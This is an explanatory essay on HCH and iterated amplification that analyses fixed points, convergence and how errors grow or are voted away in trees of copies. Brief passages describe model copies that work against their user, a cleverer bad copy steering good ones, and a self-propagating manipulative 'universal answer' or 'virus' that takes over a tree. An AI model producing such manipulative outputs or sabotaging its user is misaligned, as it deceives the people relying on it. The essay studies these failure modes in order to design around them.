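# Does HCH converge on the truth? Fixed points, stable errors and the factored cognition hypothesis

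## What HCH and iterated amplification are

HCH is an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies in the same way. The name is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Nobody expects to run HCH literally, but researchers study it because it is the ideal behind iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on questions too hard for any one person to answer or check. They disagree about whether HCH would arrive at true answers, and about whether people can break hard thinking into pieces small enough for the copies to handle.

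HCH is an attempt to define a better judgment than a person can reach alone, using only that person's judgment. A very powerful program that could predict someone's reply to any question would be useful, but its answers would reflect the same gaps and haste as the person's own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out the problem in *Implementing our considered judgment*, an early essay on the website Arbital. He wrote that if he had a function J that returned the right answer to any question, he could build a machine that computed J("What should the machine do?") and then did it. He admitted that it was far from clear what "right" meant here, and he was willing to settle for very good answers, since a very good machine could help design a better one. He had only the predictor and himself to work with, so in his proposal the program asks for his help with a probability of 1% and otherwise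 predicts what he would have said.

### Hugh and his copies

Christiano (2018) described HCH in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a post he first published in January 2016. He imagined a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer if he could consult the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

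Write H(Q, M) for the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he has machine M beside him. HCH is then a machine for which

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH)

holds for every question Q. A rule that assigns an answer, or a probability for each answer, to every possible question is a policy. HCH is a fixed point, meaning a policy that stays the same when Hugh answers every question while consulting that very policy. An equation of this kind can have one solution, several or none. Christiano thought HCH the best precise definition he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems.

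*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), the paper that presented iterated amplification, uses the example of deciding which of two designs for a city's public transit system is better. It splits this question over several levels. The version below is simplified and uses invented figures.

The Hugh who receives the original question is the root of the tree. He cannot answer it in the time he has, so he sends one question to each of three copies of himself: how the designs compare in usefulness, how they compare in total cost, and what could go wrong with each. The copy with the cost question does not see the work on usefulness or risk. He splits his question again, asking further copies about construction, yearly maintenance, and how to weigh money spent later against money spent now. The copy who receives only the construction question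 looks up some similar projects, adjusts for the differences, and answers without help.

Then the answers travel back up. The construction copy reports that design A costs 200 million more to build. A second copy reports that design B costs 10 million a year more to maintain, and a third that a yearly cost over the life of the system is equivalent to about 15 times the yearly amount paid today. The copy above them multiplies 10 million by 15, subtracts the resulting 150 million from the 200 million, and tells the root that design A is about 50 million more expensive overall. The root also receives the other two answers, that A saves six minutes a trip and that its tunnel might flood. He has to decide whether six minutes are worth 50 million and a risk of flooding. That is as much a value judgment as a factual one, and Hugh makes it without seeing the similar projects or the factor of 15.

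Each copy in such a tree is a node. The depth is the number of levels below the root, which is two in this example. The branching factor is the number of subquestions each node asks, which is three here for the nodes that ask any.

The tree ends only because of how Hugh behaves. In the comments on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion could ever stop, since a perfect copy of someone who consults the machine will consult it too. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. But if Hugh answers what he can and splits only what is too complicated for him, identical copies will act differently because they receive different questions. Vaniver's example was a mathematical conjecture that the Hugh at the root cannot prove, but could if he had lemmas A, B and C. The copy asked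 to prove lemma A finds that he needs three smaller lemmas, and the copy asked to prove the first of those can do so without further help.

### Weak and strong HCH

The transit example is a case of weak HCH, in which each copy gets one question, returns one answer and then stops. Everything a copy knows about the task has to fit into that question, which rules out even some routine tasks. Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break thinking into small tasks, gave each worker 15 minutes in its examples. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published by Ought, notes that nobody could hand the first worker a list of a million items to sort, because the worker could not read it in that time.

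Strong HCH removes the restriction partly by letting copies pass on pointers, which are references that let a worker hand over data without reading it. Ought illustrates this with 351 × 5019. Without pointers, a worker asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950, and then asks for the sum of these and one more 5019, which is 1,761,669. With pointers, the worker below might receive only "What is #1 times #2?" That worker can open either reference, or can send "Is #1 equal to 1?" further down without opening anything. Workers can pass a whole book through the tree this way, each reading only a sentence or two.

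Copies in strong HCH can also hold a conversation. A worker who has asked for the size of an American football field can go back to the same copy and ask "What about a soccer field?", and the copy can use the earlier exchange to understand the question. Messages can also contain pointers to copies, so one worker can instruct another to let two existing copies debate a question and report their arguments. Ought observes that recursion and pointers together would in principle let the workers carry out any computation, for instance by each performing one step of a simple computer. This doesn't guarantee that they would think of the right computation to carry out.

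Writers call both versions simply HCH. Christiano came to use the name for the strong version, while many of his readers use it for the weak one.

### Iterated amplification

Nobody can build the ideal HCH tree, because it is infinitely deep. With a branching factor of 10, the first nine levels below the root already contain more than a billion nodes. Christiano therefore defined versions that a real system could run. For a prediction algorithm P, one of these is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same prediction. He warned that this is not at all the same as P's prediction of HCH, and that it will generally predict worse but is easier to implement.

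Iterated amplification works towards the ideal by never building more than one level of the tree at a time. Let H be the person and A(n) the model after n rounds of training. Amplify(H, A(n)) is the person working on a question together with several copies of the current model. Distill stands for training a new model to give, quickly and by itself, the answers that this combination reaches slowly. One round is

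A(n+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, A(n))).

In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, a round begins with a question Q from a broad collection. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and the model answers it. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number, and then writes an answer to Q. The system records the whole exchange. Collecting these records takes a lot of human time, so the researchers use them to train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. The second model then answers many more questions with the main model's help, and the main model trains on the resulting questions and answers. In practice all these steps run at the same time, and the numbered rounds are a simplification.

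At the start the model answers at random. H ignores its output and answers the few questions that need no help, and the model learns to copy those answers. H can then use the model for simple questions and answer slightly harder ones, which the model also learns to answer.

One of the paper's test tasks shows how quickly this can compound. A fixed shuffle moves 64 items around, and the task is to find where a given item ends up after many repetitions. H can look up the effect of a single shuffle. To find an item's position after 2k shuffles, H asks where it is after k, then where an item starting there would be after k more. An odd number takes one extra lookup. The first round covers 2 and 3 shuffles, the second covers 4 to 7, and the fifth reaches 63, yet no round uses more than one layer of subquestions. The model learned this task and four others almost as fast as a model trained directly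 on the correct answers. A hand-written program played H throughout, so the experiment tests the training procedure but does not show whether people can divide up real questions.

Unrolling the recursion shows the link to HCH. If distillation were perfect, A(1) would answer as H does alone, because its predecessor was no use. A(2) would answer as H does with copies of H to consult, A(3) as H does when those copies have copies of their own, and A(n) like a tree of depth n − 1. This sequence is meant to approach HCH over successive rounds. Real distillation is imperfect, and it keeps only the questions and answers, not the tree that produced them, so the finished model may reach its answers in a very different way from how H divided the question.

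### Factored cognition

Both the imagined tree and the training scheme depend on the assumption that many short, separate efforts can achieve what one long effort would. This assumption has nothing to do with machine learning. Factored cognition means solving a hard intellectual task this way, by splitting it into small tasks for workers who do not see the whole.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces amplification with a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. You could look things up, do some sums and weigh a few considerations. But you would not get far if you were asked what a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry looks like and had never heard of that branch of physics. Now suppose that during those 15 minutes you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. The copies are as able and motivated as you are, and each also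 experiences only 15 minutes, but they run so fast that you see every answer immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification of you. In the next step, each copy gets 100 copies of its own, and the process repeats.

The total thinking time behind your 15 minutes grows from about 25 hours after one step to about 105 days after two and nearly 29 years after three. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach no matter how many times you repeat the step. The factored cognition hypothesis is that hard intellectual tasks in general can be solved this way.

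People disagree about how much HCH could work out. In the comments on Christiano's post, cousin_it proposed a tree of ten levels in which everyone has one day and can ask ten questions, for a total of about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this was roughly what it takes to get from no calculus to general relativity, provided the copies had pointers, and added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus.

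### Two separate questions

That exchange is about whether hard questions can be divided in this way at all. Iterated amplification, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, requires only that a person coordinating several copies of the model does somewhat better than one copy, since even a 10% gain gives the next model something to learn from. They expect this to hold for real tasks, partly because human organisations often outperform individuals.

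Whether the process settles, and on what, is a separate question from whether the task can be divided. Even when a task divides well, the process can settle on a false answer. Long multiplication is about as easy to divide as any task, but suppose Hugh firmly believes that 7 × 8 = 54. Every copy of him believes it too, so asking another copy doesn't correct the error, and the wrong figure passes into every larger product that depends on it. The resulting policy is stable. If Hugh instead forwarded every multiplication unchanged, the process would not settle on anything, although the task would be just as easy to divide.

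HCH can also converge without answering the question. Imagine a Hugh who never says more than he knows, asks only questions simpler than the one he has, and replies "I don't know" when he is stuck. His tree always comes to an end and gives one answer to each question. But suppose that understanding supersymmetry takes months of study that can't be divided into quarter-hour tasks. Then his tree will answer a question about supersymmetry with "I don't know", however deep it is.

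## When the recursion has one answer, several or none

The equation that defines HCH is easiest to study with a finite list of messages, such as all texts shorter than 10 kilobytes. A table T gives one answer from this list to every message on it. For each message, we put Hugh in a room in exactly the same starting state, let him read the message and look up as many entries of T as he likes, and record his reply. His replies form a new table, F(T). The equation for HCH then becomes T = F(T), and its solutions are the fixed points of F.

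The obvious way to look for a fixed point is to start with any table and apply F repeatedly. There are only k^k possible tables for k messages, so some table must eventually come up a second time. F always turns the same table into the same next table, so from then on the sequence repeats in a cycle, though it may take an extremely long time to get there. A fixed point is a cycle of length one, but the cycle this method reaches may be longer.

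Two yes-or-no questions are enough to show this. Suppose Hugh answers question A with the machine's answer to B, and answers B with the opposite of the machine's answer to A. If the first table has "no" to both, the second has "no" to A and "yes" to B, the third has "yes" to both, the fourth has "yes" to A and "no" to B, and the fifth has "no" to both again. The sequence goes through all four possible tables, and none of them is a fixed point.

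Now suppose Hugh stops reversing the answer about A and copies it instead. "Yes" to both is then a fixed point, and so is "no" to both. But if the first table has "yes" to A and "no" to B, the two answers swap places forever, so repeated application can fail to reach a fixed point even when two exist.

### Hugh repeats the machine

If Hugh passes every message to the machine unchanged and copies out the reply, then F(T) = T for every table T. Every table is therefore a fixed point, including one that is always right and one that answers "cheese" to everything. Applying F repeatedly never changes the starting table. Vaniver's infinite tower never produces an answer, even though any answer would satisfy the equation.

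A Hugh who does some thinking can end up in the same position. Suppose he answers "What is 60 + 60?" by asking "What is 2 × 60?", and answers "What is 2 × 60?" by asking "What is 60 + 60?" Any number satisfies the equation as long as both entries contain it, so 100 is a solution as well as 120. Each copy has rephrased his question correctly, so the wrong answer can't be traced to a mistake by any one copy.

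Christiano noticed a similar problem with chess in his Arbital essay. Hugh could judge a position by asking about every position one move later, and so on until checkmate. But chess positions can recur, and if Hugh doesn't notice this, his verdicts on the positions in a loop depend only on one another. The equation then allows any verdict on them, even though the right one is a draw.

### Hugh contradicts the machine

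Now consider a Hugh who always gives the opposite of the machine's answer to a yes-or-no question. No table with a definite answer to that question is a fixed point, and repeated application alternates between yes and no.

A solution exists if the machine may answer at random. Let p be the probability that it says yes. Hugh then says yes with probability 1 − p, and the two probabilities match when p = 1 − p, which gives p = 0.5.

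Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, applied the same idea to a version of the liar paradox. They defined an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query with questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" One program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite answer would always be wrong. But the definition lets the oracle answer at random when the probability is exactly p, so it can answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, which avoids the contradiction.

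The random answer is consistent, but it's useless for finding out whether yes or no is true. Repeated application also fails to find it. If the machine starts by answering yes with probability 0.9, the probability then alternates between 0.1 and 0.9. Mixing old and new tables can fix this. Suppose the machine takes half its answers from the latest table and half from the one before, and the answer in the first two tables is no. The probability of yes then goes to 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.625 and 0.5625, and converges to 0.5.

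Two-step cycles also occur when language models process their own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. They measured how closely each version resembled the one from two rounds earlier, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A high score could also mean that the text had stopped changing, but when they compared all the rounds, the odd-numbered versions resembled each other and so did the even-numbered ones. Switching models or prompts at each step did not break the cycle.

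The researchers attribute the cycles to the fact that paraphrasing is reversible. A sentence is a paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so a later step can always return to it. They found the same pattern when models translated a text back and forth. Hugh's work is mostly not reversible in this way, since nobody could recover a question about transit from the figure of 50 million. The experiment shows that cycles are a practical concern for repeated processes in general, but it gives little reason to expect them in HCH.

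### Every chain of subquestions ends

A question is well-founded if, for every possible table, its chain of subquestions ends at questions that Hugh answers without help. The definition has to cover every table because a wrong answer from the machine might lead Hugh to ask a question he would not otherwise have asked.

Suppose Hugh has to add 3, 5, 8 and 2. He asks for the sum of the first two numbers and the sum of the last two, and adds the replies. A copy of Hugh given two numbers asks for the "sum" of each separately, and a copy given a single number reports it. Suppose we start with a table that answers 99 to every question.

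| Round | Single numbers | 3 + 5 | 8 + 2 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 each | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 3, 5, 8, 2 | 198 | 198 | 198 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 8, 2 | 8 | 10 | 396 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 8, 2 | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The total gets worse for two rounds, then becomes correct and never changes again. Any other starting table would have led to the same last row, because the copies with single numbers never look at the table, and their answers are final after one round. The pairs depend only on those answers, so they are final after two rounds, and the total is final after three.

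The same argument works for any well-founded question. If there are d levels below the root, d + 1 rounds are enough to settle the answer, one for each level including the root. The argument also shows that there can't be two solutions, because any two fixed points must agree on every question that Hugh answers alone, then on every question that depends only on those, and so on up to the root. Chess works this way too once Hugh has dealt with the loops, and Christiano concludes in his essay that Hugh's considered judgment about who wins could be perfect.

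The argument doesn't depend on Hugh being right, so it applies equally to the Hugh who believes that 7 × 8 = 54.

### Hugh defers some of the time

Suppose that Hugh repeats the machine's answer with probability q, and otherwise ignores the machine and answers alone, in which case he is right with probability a. Let p be the probability that the machine is right. After one more round it becomes

p' = qp + (1 − q)a.

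At a fixed point p' = p, so p = qp + (1 − q)a. Subtracting qp from both sides leaves (1 − q)p = (1 − q)a, so p = a for any q below 1. HCH is therefore exactly as accurate as Hugh on his own, because when he consults, he only repeats the answer he gets.

The gap between p and a shrinks by a factor of q each round, so after n rounds

p(n) = a + (p(0) − a)qⁿ.

With q = 0.9 and a = 0.8, a machine that starts out always wrong has an accuracy of about 0.52 after ten rounds and 0.70 after twenty, and it takes 42 rounds to come within 0.01 of the limit. Someone who stopped after ten rounds would greatly underestimate the accuracy the process eventually reaches.

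Starting with a perfect machine is more awkward for HCH, because accuracy falls to 0.98 after one round and 0.87 after ten, and again approaches 0.8. Christiano had suggested on Arbital that a person who can consult J should in some sense be at least as good as J, since they can call it as often as they like. That is true of what the person could do, since this Hugh could have copied every answer, but one time in ten he used his own opinion instead.

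If Hugh is right only 30% of the time, the unique solution is right 30% of the time. The process converges from every start, but this convergence is not evidence that the answer is true. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a forum post, treats this as a general weakness of processes that stop when they are self-consistent, and counts some of Christiano's designs as examples. The stopping test refers only to the process itself, so an error in the set-up is likely to produce false convergence.

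### Conditions for existence and uniqueness

Random answers removed the contradiction for the contrary Hugh, and they remove such contradictions very generally. Christiano stated on Arbital that, for questions and answers stored as files of at most one gigabyte, at least one randomised function reflects his considered judgment. He relied on Brouwer's fixed point theorem, under which any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself has a fixed point. A convex set contains every mixture of its members.

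With a single yes-or-no question, the set is the line from 0 to 1, and a graph of Hugh's probability of saying yes against the machine's illustrates the theorem. The graph is a continuous curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at least once. The contrary Hugh's graph slopes down and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. The graph of the Hugh who repeats the machine is the diagonal, so the two probabilities are equal at every point.

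For HCH, a point in the set is a policy that gives a probability for each answer to each of finitely many questions. F is continuous if Hugh sees only a limited number of answers sampled from the machine, because a small change in the machine's probabilities then makes only a small change in the probabilities of his own answers.

Continuity would fail if Hugh could read the machine's exact probability. Suppose he says no when the machine's probability of yes is 0.5 or more, and yes otherwise. His graph then jumps over the diagonal without meeting it. Reflective oracles avoid this by allowing any probability at the jump. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that such oracles exist using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, a relative of Brouwer's that allows a range of values at each point.

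Neither theorem limits the number of solutions. Suppose Hugh asks the machine the same yes-or-no question three times and repeats the majority answer. If the machine is right with probability p each time, Hugh is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which equals p at 0, 0.5 and 1. Starting from 0.6, accuracy rises to 0.648 after one round and then climbs towards 1, while starting from 0.4 it falls towards 0. Hugh behaves identically in both cases, so whether the process ends in truth or error depends only on the starting accuracy.

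Fallenstein and colleagues found the same freedom when they used reflective oracles to model players in a game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. They showed that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some oracle makes the players follow it. If two drivers need to keep to the same side of the road, one oracle makes them both drive on the left and another makes them both drive on the right.

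A stronger condition, that F is a contraction, guarantees only one solution. The distance between two policies is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of answers to any one question. F is a contraction if there is some number c below 1 such that, for any two policies, applying F to both leaves them at most c times as far apart as before. F then cannot have two different fixed points, because applying it would leave both unchanged and so would not bring them closer. Applying F repeatedly also converges to the single solution from any starting policy, and the remaining distance is multiplied by at most c each round.

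When Hugh defers with probability 0.9, F is a contraction with c = 0.9. When he always repeats or always contradicts the machine, F doesn't shrink distances. But the Hugh who always contradicts the machine still has only one fixed point, the coin flip, so a contraction is sufficient for a unique fixed point but not necessary.

This condition is hard to meet in practice. One way to guarantee it is to have Hugh consult the machine less than once per question on average, for every question and every policy. Suppose two policies differ by at most 0.1 on any question, and Hugh makes half a lookup on average. The chance that some lookup comes out differently is then at most 0.05, so his own answers can differ by at most 0.05. But Hugh fails this test if he splits a question about transit into three parts, and dividing questions into several parts is the point of HCH. Well-foundedness suits HCH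 better because it allows any number of subquestions, as long as the chains of subquestions end.

### The universal answer

Cousin_it raised the problem of multiple solutions in 2018, also under Christiano's post. Cousin_it wrote that the process "probably has many fixed points, some of which might be weird", and gave two examples. HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Or it might be irrationally convinced that God exists, with a proof that nobody can communicate. Cousin_it also asked whether an approximation of HCH, which would not simulate many people, would lead to the right fixed point.

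The universal answer requires a text with extraordinary power over Hugh, while the belief in God requires only that each copy of him trust the machine more than himself on this question. If every copy reports that HCH is convinced and that the proof can't be put into words, the next copy has nothing to check and may well report the same. The report that HCH is convinced God does not exist would be just as stable.

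Christiano agreed, replying that if the questions aren't well-founded, HCH is not uniquely defined even once you have specified the human, and there is a whole class of solutions. If one of them is bad, somebody has to do work to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer". The definition of HCH therefore doesn't by itself determine anyone's enlightened judgment. The solution a trained model would reach also depends on its training.

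He had already discussed a similar case on Arbital, where he imagined a virus V, an answer that leads him to give V as his own answer to whatever question he is considering. If every entry in the table is V, the table is a fixed point. He thought this unlikely, because he can answer some questions directly and would hardly respond to those with a complicated virus, and because it wasn't clear that any text has such power. One question that Hugh answers without looking at the table is enough to rule out the all-V solution, although V could still fill the entries for questions where he does consult the table.

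Christiano was more worried about milder versions. When questions depend on one another in circles, or when Hugh searches through a huge number of possible answers, unexpected texts with surprising effects become more plausible, and they could spread without copying themselves perfectly. He hoped that people could examine their own reasoning closely enough to catch every plausible failure of this kind. If they couldn't, he would restrict the process to well-founded sets of questions. This restriction removes solutions supported only by themselves, but a copy who writes a manipulative answer on his own can still mislead the copies above him.

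### Making the recursion end

A depth limit is the simplest way to make every question well-founded. The bottom level has fixed answers, for example those Hugh gives without help, and a set number of levels build on it. This always produces exactly one result.

With a depth limit, however, the answer may depend on where the limit falls. If the contrary Hugh's bottom copy says no, the copy above says yes and the next says no, so each added level reverses the final answer. The Hugh who keeps rephrasing 60 + 60 can get the same answer at every depth, but that answer is still a guess. If the bottom copy runs out of levels and guesses 100, every copy above him passes on 100, and the root receives 100 whether the limit is three levels or three thousand. The bottom copy could say "I don't know" instead, but then the root learns nothing about a sum he could have done himself.

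A budget limits the total number of calls but not the shape of the tree, so a copy can use its calls on one long chain or many short ones. In the scheme that Ought describes, each copy has a budget and decides how much of it a subquestion may use. The answer comes back with the number of calls used, and the copy subtracts that from its budget. Suppose Hugh has 100 calls and allows up to 40 for the question about construction costs. If that question uses only 25, he has 75 left for the others.

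Ought wanted a guarantee that, for any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation would be enough. Defining the process for finite budgets is a first step towards that guarantee. But budgets make Hugh estimate how hard a subquestion is before exploring it. If he allows too little, a good line of inquiry stops early, and if he allows too much, too little is left for the other subquestions. A question can also have a different answer for each budget, and the contrary Hugh example shows that these answers need not converge as the budget grows.

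Richard Kennaway suggested a stricter rule in the comments on Christiano's post: Hugh should ask the machine only questions that are smaller than his own, in some sense that guarantees that the recursion ends. *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a post about which problems HCH could solve in principle, contains an example. To find out what a simple computer will be doing after i steps, Hugh asks what it was doing after i − 1 steps and what was in the neighbouring cells of its memory, then works out one step himself. Each subquestion about an earlier step has a smaller step number, and at step 0 Hugh can read the answer from the starting position. A question about step one trillion is short to write, since the number has only 13 digits, but it needs a chain of subquestions a trillion levels deep.

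Most questions don't come with a counter, and nobody has a ranking that shows whether "How much do people dislike changing trains?" is smaller than "Which transit design is better?" A copy who sees only his own question can't tell whether he is about to repeat an earlier copy's question. Vaniver proposed in the same discussion that Hugh could pass down a number showing how far the question has been divided, or even the whole list of questions above it. With the list, a copy who needs A to answer C would see that someone had already needed C to answer A. But the list grows with every level, so a copy far enough down will spend all of his 15 minutes reading it.

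A strict rule that every subquestion must be smaller would also forbid some of the most useful questions. On Arbital, Christiano hoped that an adult's considered judgment would go far beyond a four-year-old's, partly because the adult would know to ask "How should I approach this question?" That question is often harder than the original, and a copy who receives it could reasonably begin by asking how to approach it. A budget allows this until the calls run out, but the strict rule would require Hugh to choose his method without help.

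## How mistakes grow or are corrected as the tree deepens

A recursion that ends gives one answer, but each extra level adds copies who can make mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, each copy gets his step right with probability 0.99, and the final answer is right only if every step is. If the mistakes are independent, the answer is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Trees reach such sizes quickly. If every copy asks three subquestions, a tree of depth four has 121 nodes.

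Real tasks are more forgiving in one way, because many mistakes do no harm. If the copy who estimates construction costs in the transit example is wrong by 5 million, the root will probably choose the same design. Hugh may also notice an absurdly large figure. But Ought points out that a wrong answer from the middle of the tree can spoil the final answer if the workers who use it aren't careful, and that a mistake at the root always spoils it.

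One mistake also tends to be followed by another. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined AI agents doing software engineering, computer use and scientific work, in runs of 20 to 200 steps. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The agents recovered from their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed it. A copy in HCH may reason perfectly and still do no better, because he usually has only the figures other copies gave him.

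### Voting at every node

Hugh could guard against mistakes by asking several copies of himself the same question. In the simplest model, each node asks three copies the same yes-or-no question and reports the majority answer, except that with probability ε it reports the opposite. No node splits the question or adds knowledge, so the model shows only whether voting removes errors faster than the nodes introduce them.

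Let e be the probability that a copy at one level is wrong, and suppose the three copies' errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3e²(1 − e), or if all three are, which has probability e³. Together these make 3e² − 2e³. The node then reports a wrong answer if the majority was wrong and he passed it on correctly, or if it was right and he garbled it. The error one level up is therefore

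e' = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3e² − 2e³).

At a fixed point e' = e. One solution is always e = 1/2, because a majority of three coin flips is itself a coin flip, and garbling it changes nothing. Dividing out that solution leaves the quadratic (1 − 2ε)e² − (1 − 2ε)e + ε = 0, whose roots are

e = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

The expression under the root is positive only if ε is below 1/6. There are then three fixed points, and the middle one, 1/2, is unstable. As the tree deepens, an error rate slightly below 1/2 falls towards the lowest fixed point, and one slightly above 1/2 rises towards the highest.

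| Chance of garbling (ε) | Stable error rate near truth | Stable error rate near falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.021 | 0.979 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.854 |
| 0.15 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| 0.20 | none (tends to 0.5) | none (tends to 0.5) |

The copies at the bottom answer alone, and how often they are wrong determines which of the two error rates a deep tree approaches. With ε = 0.1, the error rate at the root approaches 14.6% if the bottom copies are wrong 40% of the time, and 85.4% if they are wrong 60% of the time. In the second case, Hugh would have done better to answer by himself.

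Above the threshold, each level adds errors faster than voting removes them. With ε = 0.2, even if the bottom copies are always right, the error rate is 20% after one level, 26% after two and 42% after ten. It approaches 50%, at which point the root's answer carries no information about what the bottom copies knew.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

This formula comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in 1952 how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed. In his lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*, he analysed a part that outputs the majority of three yes-or-no signals and found the same three fixed points and the threshold of 1/6.

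The threshold applies only when the three signals are supposed to be identical. If a part combines three different signals, an error in any one of them may make its output wrong. When each signal is wrong with probability e, the output can be wrong with probability up to ε + 3e, which is always more than e. The same is true when Hugh adds up three different costs, so a tree that divides questions needs voting in addition to the ordinary work.

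Von Neumann built every stage of the machine in triplicate and took a vote on each output before the next part combined the results. He could prove that this controls errors only if each part's error probability, ε, is below 0.0073, a far stricter limit than 1/6. For a final error of 2%, each part may fail only 0.41% of the time. Each additional stage roughly triples the number of parts, so 20 stages multiply it by about 3.5 billion. He called the procedure impractical and went on to a second method, which carries each signal on a large bundle of lines and repeatedly restores the majority within the bundle.

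Later work raised the noise limit and reduced the number of extra parts needed. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2023) lists the main results. Hajek and Weller proved that, with a better choice of parts, three-input machines can carry out any yes-or-no computation at noise levels up to 1/6. Evans and Schulman extended this to votes with more inputs. Their formula gives a threshold of about 23% for five inputs and 27% for seven, and the threshold approaches 50% as inputs are added. These proofs cover circuits in which each output goes to only one place, as in a weak HCH tree. For circuits in general, von Neumann's bundles multiply the number of parts by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size.

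Tan and colleagues also studied signals with more than two possible values. If errors scatter evenly over q values and the votes are large enough, reliable computation is possible at any noise rate below (q − 1)/q. With ten possible answers the limit is 90%, because the right answer can be the most common one even if only 11% of voters give it. Voting on open questions could therefore work better than voting on yes-or-no questions, as long as the voters who are wrong give different wrong answers.

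### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to apply this idea to iterated amplification. Combining many copies of a model makes the system more capable but also adds chances to fail. If a person consults ten copies and each has a 1% chance of failing badly, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. Over several rounds of training, even a tiny failure rate could grow until failure is almost certain.

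He assumed that a copy behaves well with probability 1 − ε and works against its user with probability ε. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw three copies at random.
2. Let them discuss the question for a while, and have each propose an answer.
3. Have each copy vote for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

When ε = 0.01, two or more of the three copies are bad only 0.03% of the time, and Christiano accepted failure in those cases. Exactly one is bad 2.9% of the time. If the final choice were random, the bad proposal would win a third of those cases, and the failure rate would still be about 1%. The procedure helps only if the two good copies recognise each other's proposals as good more often than chance. If they reduce the bad proposal's chance of winning to one in ten, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%, and repeating the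 procedure can lower it further.

Whether voting corrects enough errors depends on how fast amplification adds them. Suppose each round of amplification multiplies the failure rate by ten, and a perfect vote then turns a rate of ε into 3ε². The failure rate then falls from round to round only if it starts below about 1 in 300. A rate of 0.001 grows to 0.01 and then shrinks to 0.0003. A rate of 0.01 grows to 0.1 and shrinks only to about 0.03, and the next round makes it worse.

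Christiano argued that correcting mistakes in the tree is harder than correcting errors in an ordinary computer, because a computation has one right result, on which all the working copies agree, while a question may have many good answers. If each copy chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which good answer to support, voting can't reduce the 1% failure rate. He added that the copies need roughly equal abilities, because a much cleverer bad copy could steer the good ones towards the worse of their own two proposals. Copies that spend time on criticism also have less time to work on the question.

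A series of decisions adds another difficulty. Three good copies may propose different first moves, each as part of a different plan. After they vote for one move, only the copy that proposed it knows how to continue, and if that copy then fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano's remedy was to have the copies develop a shared plan that any of them could continue. He thought the whole approach was plausible but far from certain, and warned that without it, cascading failures could make it impossible to build a powerful, well-behaved system out of weak ones.

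### Shared blind spots

All these calculations assume that failures are at least partly independent, which is a strange assumption for copies of one person. If three copies of Hugh start in the same state and read the same question, they give the same answer, and a vote among them corrects nothing. Voting can help if Hugh's answers vary by chance. It will catch a slip that he makes one time in twenty, but if he believes that 7 × 8 = 54, the majority will answer 54 every time.

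The majority is wrong at least as often as all the copies are wrong together, so voting can't push the error below that rate. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a more exact theorem. Suppose a shared cause, such as training or the wording of the question, affects all the voters, who otherwise err independently. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared cause leaves each voter less than 50% likely to be right.

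For example, suppose Hugh is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions, and 40% of the time on the one question in twenty that touches a blind spot. On his own he is wrong 12.5% of the time. A majority vote among an unlimited number of copies of him would be wrong 5% of the time, because accuracy on the blind-spot questions would fall from 40% to zero.

Language models show the same pattern when their repeated answers to a question are put to a vote. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, gave two small models 198 graduate-level science questions and drew 64 answers to each. Taking the most common answer raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. The averages rose because of large gains on a minority of questions. On most questions (56.6% for the first model and 65.7% for the second), voting slightly lowered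 the chance of a right answer.

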